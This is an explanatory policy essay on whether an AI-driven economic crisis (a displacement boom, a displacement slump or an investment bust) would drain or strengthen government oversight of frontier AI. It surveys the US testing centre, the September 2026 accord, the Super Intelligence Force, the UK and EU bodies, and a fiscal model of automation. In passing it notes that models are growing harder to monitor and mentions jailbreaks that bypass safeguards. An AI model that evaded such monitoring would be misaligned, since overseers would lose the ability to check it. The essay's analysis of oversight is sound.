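# Would an AI-caused economic crisis weaken government oversight of frontier AI or tighten it?

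## The two predictions and the government bodies concerned

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American, build these systems. Oversight means governments finding out what the systems can do, judging the risk, and making developers act on the result. Several governments have set up small offices to do this, none of them before 2023.

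AI could also damage the economy by putting large numbers of people out of work, shrinking the taxes that governments collect on wages, or causing a financial crash if investors lose faith in AI companies. There are two opposing predictions about how such a crisis would affect oversight. The drain argument says that the government would have too little money, too little time and too few experts to oversee anyone. The state-control argument says that the government would tighten its control over AI companies, perhaps even take them over. Each prediction depends on several claims and could fail if any one of them is false.

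### The two arguments, step by step

The drain argument runs as follows.

1. AI causes an economic crisis. This may be a recession, unrest, or fiscal strain, which is a growing gap between what a government has committed to spend and what its taxes bring in.
2. The government looks for savings, and the legislature cuts or freezes the budget of the agency that tests frontier AI.
3. Ministers and legislators give their time to unemployment, banks and public order. Nobody senior reads the agency's findings.
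4. The agency's experts leave for better-paid work, or their superiors move them to crisis duties.
5. The agency tests fewer systems, later and less thoroughly, and developers feel less pressure to fix what it finds.
6. Developers go on building more capable systems in the meantime, so the lapse falls in the years when it does most harm.

The state-control argument starts from the same event.

1. AI causes an economic crisis.
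2. Voters and politicians blame the AI companies, or decide that the companies have become too important to leave alone.
3. The executive finds the legal means to act. These may be emergency powers, which let it move faster or further than ordinary law allows once stated conditions are met, or the terms that come with a bailout or a public shareholding.
4. Officials use those means to tell developers what they may train, what they may release and what they must report.
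5. The officials in charge use their control to find and reduce the dangers of the systems, rather than to protect jobs, raise revenue or gain a military lead.

Both arguments could be partly right, since a government could easily lose money and staff in a crisis while gaining legal authority over the companies. But they contradict each other about attention. Under the drain argument, officials neglect AI because they are busy dealing with its consequences, while under the state-control argument they focus on AI because they regard it as the cause. A lot therefore depends on whether people blame AI for the crisis. The connection is clear if employers announce that AI has replaced their staff, but a debt scare two years later might have several plausible causes.

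The step that looks weakest in the drain argument is the cut to the testing agency, because the sums are so small that a finance ministry would save almost nothing. In the state-control argument, it is the claim that control would improve safety, because a government can own an AI company outright and still never learn whether its models are dangerous.

### What a government needs in order to oversee anything

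State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. For the oversight of frontier AI, it consists of money, political attention, expert staff and legal authority. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press article, compares AI testing with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for road vehicles, crashes cars into walls with dummies inside. Government researchers analyse the data, share it with the public and set national standards.

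A car safety regulator needs money, engineers, political attention and legal authority, and if any one is missing, the cars on the road stay as dangerous as they were. Without money, the regulator has no cars to crash-test. Without engineers, it can't judge from the sensor readings whether a car is safe. Without political attention, its findings go to a department whose leaders have no time to approve a new standard. Without legal authority, it can issue the standard only as advice, which a manufacturer facing an expensive redesign can decline.

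The same holds for AI, except that the testing is less mature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps without a person prompting each one) that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct. An agent can pass that check and still have made a serious mistake along the way, which a tester can find only by going through every step it took. There is no standard process for this yet, so expert staff matter more than in car testing, where the procedure is well established.

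The four parts can partly substitute for one another. A law that requires developers to pay for outside tests reduces the need for public money, and an interested president can find money and people quickly. This complicates the drain argument, because oversight could survive a crisis that empties the treasury if the government can make the companies pay. The government would still need staff who can understand the test reports.

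### Why a lapse of a year or two could matter

The last step of the drain argument depends on timing. Some researchers plan to give AI systems much of the work of making AI safe: looking for flaws in other models, devising tests, and checking whether methods of control hold up. The plan needs systems that are good enough to do useful research but not yet catastrophically dangerous. The period when both are true is the alignment window, and nobody knows how long it will last. If it lasts two years, a single bad budget could halt government oversight for half of it, because the US Congress funds agencies a year at a time. During that year no public body would be checking whether developers put their AI systems to work on safety or on the next product, whether the resulting safety research is sound, or whether it is time to stop. The checking may also get harder as the window closes. OpenAI,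 in *People must remain in control of the future*, writes that models have become more difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable, and proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold of capability. OpenAI is arguing for standards it would help to shape, but its admission that its own products are getting harder to monitor is probably worth taking at face value.

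The drain argument is weaker if the window stays open for a long time, since a one-year lapse does little harm in a ten-year window. A crisis deep enough to ruin an agency's budget might also dry up investment in AI, which would slow the developers and lengthen the window. The argument is most worrying if the crisis hurts government budgets but not AI companies.

### Who oversees frontier AI at the end of 2026

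The main testing body in the United States is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, found that its role had hardly changed. It evaluates models, develops guidance and voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers and acts as the industry's primary contact in government. None of this gives it the power to demand access to a model or to block its release.

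The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That matches the "up to" 10 million dollars that Congress gave the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The same article describes a bill that would put the centre into law, so that a future Commerce Secretary could not simply abolish it. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. It would authorize 20 million dollars a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called his own figure insufficient and offered two amendments, one to raise it to 100 million and another to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.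 He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

The bill does not appear to have become law since. An Associated Press report from after mid-October still puts the centre's funding at 10 million dollars and mentions no new statute. The centre's present name also differs from the one in the bill, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends 81.06 billion dollars in total for the departments and agencies the bill covers, and lists AI research at the centre's parent institute among the work it supports. A committee's recommendation supplies no money until both chambers pass a bill and the president signs it. The centre's 10 million dollars is about 0.012 percent of the recommended total, and Obernolte's 100 million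 would be about 0.12 percent. Closing the centre would save so little that the need to save money would not force Congress to cut its funding in a crisis.

Lack of money was not the failure in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). It set up a voluntary framework for developers and gave a central place in it to the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service (heise online, *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*). The NSA is to develop a secret benchmark with the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA for deciding which models count as frontier models. The White House's text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs one office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists and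 another to find out whether existing grant programmes have money to spare for detecting software vulnerabilities. A president can give such directions alone, but only Congress can supply new money.

About a week later, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, though it kept testing models internally. The article relies on unnamed sources, but Associated Press later confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing and reported that members of Congress began asking about it in August. By the autumn the centre had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to an office of the White House.

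This is a small test of the state-control argument, and a discouraging one for the argument's last step. The White House tightened its control over model evaluation, and the public could no longer see the results. Officials acted because they were worried about models that can carry out cyberattacks, not because of an economic crisis. The outcome may still change, as some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

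The voluntary accord came next. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes it at length. Each company undertakes four things:

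- to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure that the models do not break into technical systems;
- to empower an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and that problems get fixed;
- to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
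- to give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving the reports and seeing that the company acts on them.

The signatories add that it may make sense, over time, to turn these steps into law. The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard points out in *US AI accord*, so the six companies' audits may not be comparable. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. In early December, after a meeting between the companies and US officials, iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that the companies had promised to have internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of the year, and that the independent oversight committee should meet by January 31, 2027.

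The accord does not meet the definition of oversight, because the companies find out what their systems can do, judge the risk and decide what follows, while the government learns only what they choose to pass on. The drain argument applies less to the accord, since it costs the Treasury almost nothing and a fiscal squeeze would not affect it. Financial trouble at the companies could, however, because they pay for the teams and the auditors.

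A few days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs this task force of senior officials, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times, in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, lists three vice chairs: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force's subjects range from cybersecurity and standards for advanced models to civil liberties and the possible harm of too much regulation.

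The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, and commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The charter gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. One of the vice chairs is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the Force's leaders warned companies against late notification, but that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. According to Hindustan Times, the charter does raise the question of whether the law should require such notification. The newspaper also quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who complained that the Force has no durable strategy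 authorized by Congress.

The Force thus has the attention of people close to the president, which the testing centre lacks. But it has no statute of its own, and its members have other jobs, so they could stop paying attention to AI as quickly as they started. A director of national intelligence who spends October on AI may well spend a recession on something else, and no law would require him to return to AI.

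Britain and the European Union have split the four parts differently. The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most capable models and researches their risks. It has money and specialists but no statutory power over developers, who give it access voluntarily. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is nearly the opposite. It enforces the parts of the AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to change or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But all six companies that signed the American accord have their headquarters in the United States, and the EU has power over them only because they want to sell in Europe.

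| Body | Mandate | Legal power over developers | Latest budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Evaluate models, develop voluntary standards and guidance, act as the industry's main contact in government | None; works through voluntary agreements | 10 million dollars a year (Associated Press); a House bill would authorize 20 million (Roll Call) | No confirmed count; Associated Press calls the unit tiny |
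| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordinate federal AI policy and report to the president within 120 days | None of its own | No separate budget reported | A chair, three vice chairs and other members, most of them officials with other posts |
| September 2026 accord (US) | Four layers of controls and audits inside each company | None; voluntary | The companies pay | The companies' own teams and the auditors they hire |
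| AI Security Institute (UK) | Test the most capable models and research their risks | None in statute; developers give access voluntarily | Roughly 80 million dollars a year, going by the comparison in Associated Press | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| AI Office (EU) | Enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Through the Commission: demand documents, evaluate models, order changes or withdrawal, impose fines | No confirmed figure for 2026 | More than 140 planned in 2024 |

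## Three kinds of AI-caused economic crisis

An AI-caused economic crisis could make the companies that build frontier AI richer than ever or bankrupt some of them, and governments would find oversight much harder in one case than in the other. Such a crisis could take three main forms. In a displacement boom, AI takes over work while output grows quickly, so the country gets richer but many workers do not. In a displacement slump, people who lose their jobs to AI cut their spending, other businesses lose sales, and borrowers default. In an investment bust, investors stop funding data centres and new models because they no longer expect to earn their money back.

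The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is considering similar possibilities. In November 2026 its chair, Kevin Warsh, described three that his staff were modelling: broadly shared gains, "substantial labor market disruption", and a fall in share prices that slows the economy. Freedom Bunker's *Gensler Warns AI Bubble Will Burst Before 2028* (2026) quotes him as calling them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts".

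### Displacement boom: jobs disappear while output grows

The most detailed account of a displacement boom is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It models the US economy up to 2030 as a very large number of tasks, and employers give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. AI makes machines cheaper for tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), so employers need fewer workers in those jobs. Those who lose their jobs have to look for work elsewhere, which takes time.

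Meanwhile the work that AI can't do becomes more valuable. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026), a plain-language companion to the model, gives the example of construction: if AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects go ahead and builders' wages rise.

Korinek and colleagues ran three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. In the extreme one, AI affects about half the tasks that cognitive workers performed in 2025. It more than doubles productivity on those tasks, automates 90 percent of them, and creates no new ones for people. By 2030 the economy is growing at 15.4 percent a year and output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent overall and 17.9 percent among cognitive workers. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 60 percent to 45 percent.

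Total wages can hold steady even as labour's share of national income falls. Suppose that national income without AI would have been 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, national income is about 132. Workers get 45 percent of that, which is still about 60, so the whole gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher, at about 73. But cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less per job than they would have without AI and hold far fewer jobs, while pay in other occupations is 34 percent higher.

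This would be a crisis for millions of households in a country that could afford to help them. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a government transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would make up the cognitive workers' losses and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that no government has ever made transfers on that scale because of a new technology.

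Servaas Storm, a Dutch economist interviewed in Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, considers this combination impossible. He asks who would buy all the extra output if more than one in nine American workers had no job. Part of the answer is that total wages don't fall in the model, so total spending out of wages need not fall either. But growth of 15 percent also requires the owners of capital to spend or invest their enormous gains as fast as they come in, and nothing guarantees that. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they left out business cycles and financial disruption, and their model can't produce a spiral in which job losses cut demand and cause more job losses. Storm's other objection, that productivity has never risen so fast, is weaker, since Korinek and colleagues already say that the extreme scenario goes well beyond any event in history.

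The unemployment figure also depends on how quickly employers cut pay. If pay for cognitive work adjusts at once, it falls by more than 42 percent and hardly anyone in those occupations stays unemployed. If it adjusts very slowly, 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. In a worse case, still within the ranges the paper considers, AI replaces people as thoroughly as in the extreme scenario but raises productivity only as much as in the middle one, and capital expands slowly. Output is then only 7 percent higher, workers' total income falls, and compensating the cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain in output.

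Korinek and colleagues use the extreme scenario as a case to reason with and attach no probability to it. Some of the economists who reviewed the model for Anthropic thought it was better read as a thought experiment. In the middle scenario, the economy grows at 5.4 percent a year and unemployment is 4.6 percent, which would not normally be called a crisis. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. If so, mass unemployment would arrive in the same years as the systems that most need oversight.

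### Displacement slump: lost wages drag down the economy

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), by CitriniResearch, a small firm of market analysts, is a fictional memo from June 2028. It looks back on a "Global Intelligence Crisis" that unfolds as follows.

1. Companies use AI coding tools to build software that they used to buy, or threaten to, and software vendors lose revenue.
2. The vendors dismiss staff and spend the savings on AI. Other companies with large office staffs do the same.
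3. Office workers who lose their jobs take worse-paid work and spend less. Because they used to earn well, a 2 percent fall in office employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent, after two or three quarters in which families live on their savings.
4. Businesses that sell to consumers lose sales, and they protect their profits by replacing more people with AI.
5. Software companies that borrowed against future subscriptions default. Much of the lenders' money came from life insurance and annuity customers, so the losses reach ordinary households.
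6. Homeowners with excellent credit records begin to miss mortgage payments, because they borrowed on the strength of salaries that no longer exist.

At the end of the story, unemployment is 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38 percent from its peak, and the labour share has dropped to 46 percent. Federal revenue is 12 percent below the official forecast.

The companies that supply AI still do well in this crisis. Citrini gives the example of a business that used to spend 100 million dollars a year on employees and 5 million on AI. It now spends 70 million on employees and 20 million on AI, so its total costs have fallen by 15 million dollars while its AI suppliers earn four times as much from it. In an ordinary recession companies cut their technology budgets, but in this one they buy more AI to reduce their payroll, which is a larger expense.

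The labour share collapses in both Citrini's story and Anthropic's extreme scenario, so something else must explain the difference between a boom and a slump. Much of the difference comes from what happens to pay in the jobs that AI can't do. In Anthropic's model, demand for electricians and nurses grows so fast that their wages soar. In Citrini's story, former product managers drive for Uber, and the extra drivers push everyone's earnings down. Which outcome we get probably depends on how quickly people can retrain and whether customers still have the money to hire an electrician.

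Citrini presented its memo as a scenario rather than a prediction, but it still alarmed investors. Paul Krugman, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, said in *Talking with Barry Ritholtz* that it fitted neither of the usual stories, in which AI eliminates all the office jobs or a bubble bursts. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, set out the main objections. He argues that employers adopt new technology slowly. Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s. Established companies also have procedures and a reputation that customers rely on, so a cheap copy of their software won't necessarily win their business. And if several AI companies sell similar models, competition will keep prices low. The businesses that use AI could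 then cut their own prices, sell more and hire people for other work.

Rajan's last point matters most for the slump because it explains how demand could recover without government help. He thinks current trends favour competition. But he also considers Citrini too optimistic in one respect, because one or two companies could pull ahead and charge high prices. They would then keep most of the gains while their customers went on laying off staff. Adoption speed is harder to judge, and the 1920s may be a poor guide to it, because the telephone exchange needed new equipment in every town, whereas a company can start using an AI model through software it already has.

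### Investment bust: the money for AI runs out

The third kind of crisis, the bursting of an AI investment bubble, could start without job losses. In a November 12 conversation published in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Jared Bernstein, a former adviser to President Biden, said that AI was probably a bubble. According to his figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, the industry has invested more than $1 trillion since 2024 and plans to invest about $6 trillion through 2030, but its revenue is just under $300 billion. He estimated that it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion in revenue to justify the spending.

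Furman was less sure, and recalled that he had called Tesla a bubble in 2017. He did see a weakness in the business, because customers can easily switch from one company's chatbot to another's. Google could dominate search because everyone wanted the best search engine, but an AI company that raises its prices may lose its customers.

A bust could reach the wider economy through investment, share prices and debt. The effect of lower investment on the US economy is smaller than it looks. Furman credited the AI boom with 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points of US growth, but he also estimated that imports make up about 75 percent of data-centre investment. Krugman concluded that a fall in spending would mostly affect Taiwan and Korea.

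Share prices matter more for the United States. Bernstein described the wealth effect in an interview with Connecticut Public (2025): when shares tumble, people are less wealthy, so they spend less, and consumer spending is what has kept the economy growing. Fraza's *Пол Кругман попередив про ризик рецесії у США через ІІ-бульбашку* (2026) reports Krugman's estimate that American shares would lose about 25 trillion dollars if their total value returned to its 2019 level relative to GDP. That equals about 80 percent of a year's output, although the loss would be in asset values, not output.

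The economists disagree about what would follow. According to Fraza, Krugman thinks a recession is almost inevitable if the bubble bursts, and that it could be worse than the one after the dot-com crash of 2000. Furman observed that stock-market crashes alone rarely cause recessions. In an interview quoted by Freedom Bunker, Gary Gensler, who headed the US securities regulator under Biden, predicts a downturn before November 2028 that is "as significant as" the dot-com bust but milder than 2008. The outcome depends largely on debt, because a borrower who defaults passes the loss on to the lender, while a shareholder's loss may go no further. Bernstein worried about opaque loans and circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases.

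Governments normally respond to a recession by spending more. Krugman forecast that if the bust came within two years there would be no stimulus, because the president and Congress could not agree on one. Furman would not guess what Trump might do, but noted that Trump had acted aggressively during the pandemic and might like to sign stimulus cheques. Bernstein put the federal deficit at more than 6 percent of GDP, which opponents could use to argue against a stimulus. If Krugman is right, Congress would also have no rescue law to which it could attach safety conditions for AI companies.

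A bust would hurt AI developers directly. Truthdig puts Anthropic's non-cancellable spending commitments over the next decade at roughly 1 trillion dollars. A company with such commitments has to keep paying for computing power even if its revenue disappoints and investors refuse to put in more. Gensler expects the large companies to survive and the bankruptcies to come among the "neoclouds", which borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Their failure would slow the construction of new data centres, but a developer with cash left could rent the existing ones cheaply.

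### How one crisis can lead to another

These crises could easily occur together, because companies do much of their automating in recessions. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, that earlier technology had made easy to automate. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* reports their finding that 88 percent of the fall in the share of Americans who held these jobs between 1990 and 2017 happened during recessions or in the months just before and after them.

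Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, applied this finding to AI in a May 2024 speech, reprinted in Eurasia Review's *Crisis Amplifier?*. She said that when profits are high, a company can invest in automation and still keep workers who now contribute less, but in a downturn it lets them go to save money and doesn't hire them back afterwards. The effects of automation therefore stay hidden for years and then appear all at once. After the 2008 financial crisis, many firms automated routine work instead of rehiring, and employment recovered unusually slowly. AI would expose more people to the same process because it can also do skilled office work. She estimated that AI could replace 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies.

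Gopinath described two other ways AI could deepen a recession. Investment firms increasingly let AI models decide what to buy and sell. In an unfamiliar crisis, those models might all sell the same assets at once, and the falling prices would seem to confirm that selling was right. Manufacturers that plan production with AI forecasts could make a series of mistakes if the models were trained on data from a period of steady growth.

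According to her, Jaimovich and Siu found that nearly 90 percent of automation-related job losses came in the first year of recessions, whereas Planet Money's version of the result counts the whole of each recession and the months around it. Planet Money's version still supports her argument, but the evidence covers only three American recessions and only routine jobs. Planet Money also points out that a recession might leave companies with less money to spend on AI.

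Even so, an investment bust could plausibly lead to lasting unemployment. If investors lost faith in AI companies, shares would fall, people would spend less, and employers could use the recession to replace staff they had kept on during the boom with AI. Furman said of this possibility, "That terrifies me". It could happen even if AI companies don't prosper. Planet Money suggests that fierce competition could deprive them of profits while making AI cheap for employers that want to cut their wage bills.

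Displacement could also cause a bust. Rajan expects that if AI put many people out of work while one company approached a monopoly, governments would almost certainly tax or regulate away much of that company's profit. He asks how the AI companies would then pay their debts. A government that protected workers in this way might set off a financial crisis, and ministers who understood this risk would hesitate to act.

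Truthdig cites a calculation by the Economist that AI would need about 3 trillion dollars of revenue by 2030 to give investors a normal return, which is nearly a fifth of what American employers pay all their workers. This suggests that the investment boom could cause an economic crisis by succeeding as well as by failing, because earning that much might involve displacing many workers. Truthdig goes further and concludes that AI must either displace workers on a huge scale or disappoint its investors, but AI companies sell worldwide, and some of their revenue could come from products that replace nobody.

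### Effects on the state and on AI developers

| Crisis | Tax revenue | AI companies' wealth | Speed of AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement boom | Wage taxes stall; total revenue depends on how much the state collects from the owners of capital | Rises steeply | Speeds up, as profits pay for more computing power |
| Displacement slump | Falls; 12 percent below forecast in Citrini's story | Rises for as long as employers replace wages with AI | Continues, perhaps faster |
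| Investment bust | Falls along with share prices, and further if a recession follows | Falls; heavily indebted suppliers suffer most | Slows, though survivors can rent computing power cheaply |
| Investment bust followed by lasting layoffs | Falls, and recovers late | Falls, then recovers for the survivors | Slows, then picks up as employers buy AI to save on wages |

The drain argument is strongest for a displacement slump, when the government loses revenue and has to support millions of unemployed people while developers have the money to build more capable systems. In a displacement boom, the government would have a richer country to tax, but the companies could hire almost any expert and spend heavily on lobbying. An investment bust weakens developers as well as the state, and a lapse in oversight does less harm while development is slow. A developer short of money might also accept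 conditions it would otherwise refuse, or cut its own safety work to save money.

### Is any of them under way?

By early December 2026, neither a displacement boom nor a displacement slump had begun in the United States. AI shares had fallen far enough that an investment bust might have been starting, but the damage had not spread to the wider economy.

The latest employment figures are weak but not alarming. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its earlier counts for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists the revised gains as 3,000 jobs in September and 144,000 in October, which brings the three-month average to 47,000 jobs a month. But unemployment was only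 4.0 percent, and Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports little or no change in any major industry. If AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, employment in the industries that employ them should have dropped.

Other figures look healthier. Private employers added 76,000 jobs in November, according to the payroll company ADP (The Business Times, *US companies added 76,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The same article attributes solid economic growth to consumer spending and investment in AI. It also reports that job openings rose in October to their highest level in more than two years and that layoffs fell. In Citrini's story, job openings were down 15 percent from a year earlier by October.

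WPXI's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026), a preview of the official figures, credits AI with creating jobs. Factories added 101,000 jobs between January and October, after losing 113,000 in 2025, and construction firms added 95,000, partly because of data centres. Some economists quoted in the article think the country needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because there are fewer immigrants and more retirements. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the poor November figure to high interest rates and inflation rather than to AI.

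Workers' share of national income is a more worrying sign. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that it fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's model starts the share at 60 percent, evidently using a different measure. Hourly pay rose by only 3.0 percent in the year to November. But workers' share had been falling for decades before AI could have affected it, so the record low does not show that AI is the cause.

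The good figures also don't rule out future displacement. Korinek and colleagues point out that small effects so far are consistent with both a modest future and the very beginning of an extreme one. In their model, the scenarios hardly differ until after 2027.

The signs of an investment bust are much stronger. Krugman (2026) noted in *After the Bubble Bursts* that by November 8, shares in the large companies that build data centres had fallen 27 percent from their peak, and the cost of insuring against default on AI companies' bonds had soared. Later that month, *AI Bubble Update*, a post on Bernstein's newsletter econjared, put the fall at 18 percent for the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, 12 percent for the S&P 500 and 43 percent for chip makers. Anthropic's newly listed shares also fell. Bernstein judged that the bubble appeared to be bursting but that the wider economy was still holding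 up. Share prices then jumped when the chip maker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, so it was far from clear whether the fall would continue.

Data-centre construction reached a record annual rate of 105.2 billion dollars in October, nearly double that of a year earlier. That doesn't rule out a bust, because builders were working on projects that companies had approved before the November falls. If investors have turned away from AI, this will show up in projects that companies cancel or fail to start in 2027.

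## From falling wage taxes to an oversight agency's budget

The drain argument assumes that AI leaves the government short of money, which is uncertain. The automation that shrinks wages as a share of income also makes the economy larger, giving the government more to tax. Whether its budget gets better or worse depends on how differently it taxes wages and profits, and on how it changes its spending. Even a large national deficit would not necessarily lead to cuts at an agency that costs $10 million a year.

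### The deficit equation

Most European countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital, which means profits, rents and other returns to owners. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, work out what this does to a government's budget when machines take over tasks from people. They write the deficit as

$$b = s_E - \left(\tau_L s_L + \tau_K s_K + \tau_c s_C + \tilde{\tau}\right)$$

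Apart from the tax rates, every term is a share of value added, which is roughly what the country produces in a year.

| Term | Meaning | EU figure for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ | Primary deficit: the government's spending minus its revenue, leaving out interest on its debt | The result to calculate |
| $s_E$ | Spending on public services such as schools, hospitals and defence | 18.3 percent |
| $s_L$ | Labour share | 51.9 percent |
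| $s_K$ | Share of income that goes to owners of capital, which is whatever workers don't receive | 48.1 percent |
| $s_C$ | Private consumption, which is everything except public services | 81.7 percent |
| $\tau_L$ | Tax rate on labour income | 37.0 percent |
| $\tau_K$ | Tax rate on capital income | 19.6 percent |
| $\tau_c$ | Tax rate on private consumption | 19.6 percent |
| $\tilde{\tau}$ | All other taxes, minus pensions, other cash benefits and any remaining spending | Constant by assumption |

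On these figures, EU governments collect about 19 percent of value added from labour, 9 percent from capital and 16 percent from consumption. The total is nearly 45 percent, far more than public services cost. Much of the difference pays for pensions and other cash benefits, which take 17.6 percent.

Suppose a country taxes wages at 40 percent and capital income at 20 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of its output. If output is 100, the government collects 24 from workers and 8 from the owners of capital, for a total of 32. If automation then lowers the workers' share to 55 percent and output stays the same, the government collects 22 from workers and 9 from owners, for a total of 31. Revenue falls by 1 percent of output because 5 percent of output has moved from workers to owners, whose tax rate is 20 points lower.

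This assumes output stays at 100. If automation also raises output by 12 percent, the government collects 31 percent of 112, or 34.7, which is 8.5 percent more revenue than before, even though the labour share has fallen. If the budget balanced at the start and spending grows by 12 percent along with the economy, the government has a deficit of 1.1. If it keeps spending at 32, it has a surplus of 2.7.

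In this example, output has to grow by only 3.2 percent for revenue to hold steady. Revenue would rise even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where the labour share is 45 percent and output is 132. The same tax rates would then bring in 38.3, about a fifth more than before. But in a displacement slump, where output falls by 3 percent and the labour share drops to 55 percent, revenue falls to 30.1, about 6 percent less than before, just when more people claim unemployment benefit.

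### What automation could do to European budgets

To estimate how large these effects could be, Bastani and colleagues built a model of an economy with two sectors, public services and the market sector. In each sector, machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. When the model is fitted to 2023 EU data, machines do about 54 percent of the tasks in the market sector but only 22 percent in public services, where teaching and nursing still need a lot of people.

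In the main case, AI then automates a further 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and each automated task at first costs 20 percent less than before. Firms can rent as much capital as they like at the world price. Everyone who loses a task finds other work.

The effect on the deficit depends on what the government does about public services. If it lets them grow as fast as people's demand for them, the deficit rises by 0.87 percent of value added while output grows by 12 percent. Nearly all of the increase in the deficit comes from taxes. The labour share falls by about 4.5 points, and multiplying that by the EU's 17.4-point gap between the two tax rates gives 0.79 percent of value added. The remainder comes from Baumol's cost disease. Automation raises wages across the economy, so services that rely on people become more expensive compared with other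 goods.

If the government instead provides as many school places and hospital treatments as before, the deficit falls by 1.54 percent of value added. The lost tax revenue is slightly larger in this case, but the cost of public services shrinks enough relative to the economy to outweigh it. Voters might not accept this, since private consumption would grow by 17 percent while public services stayed the same. Public services could grow by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

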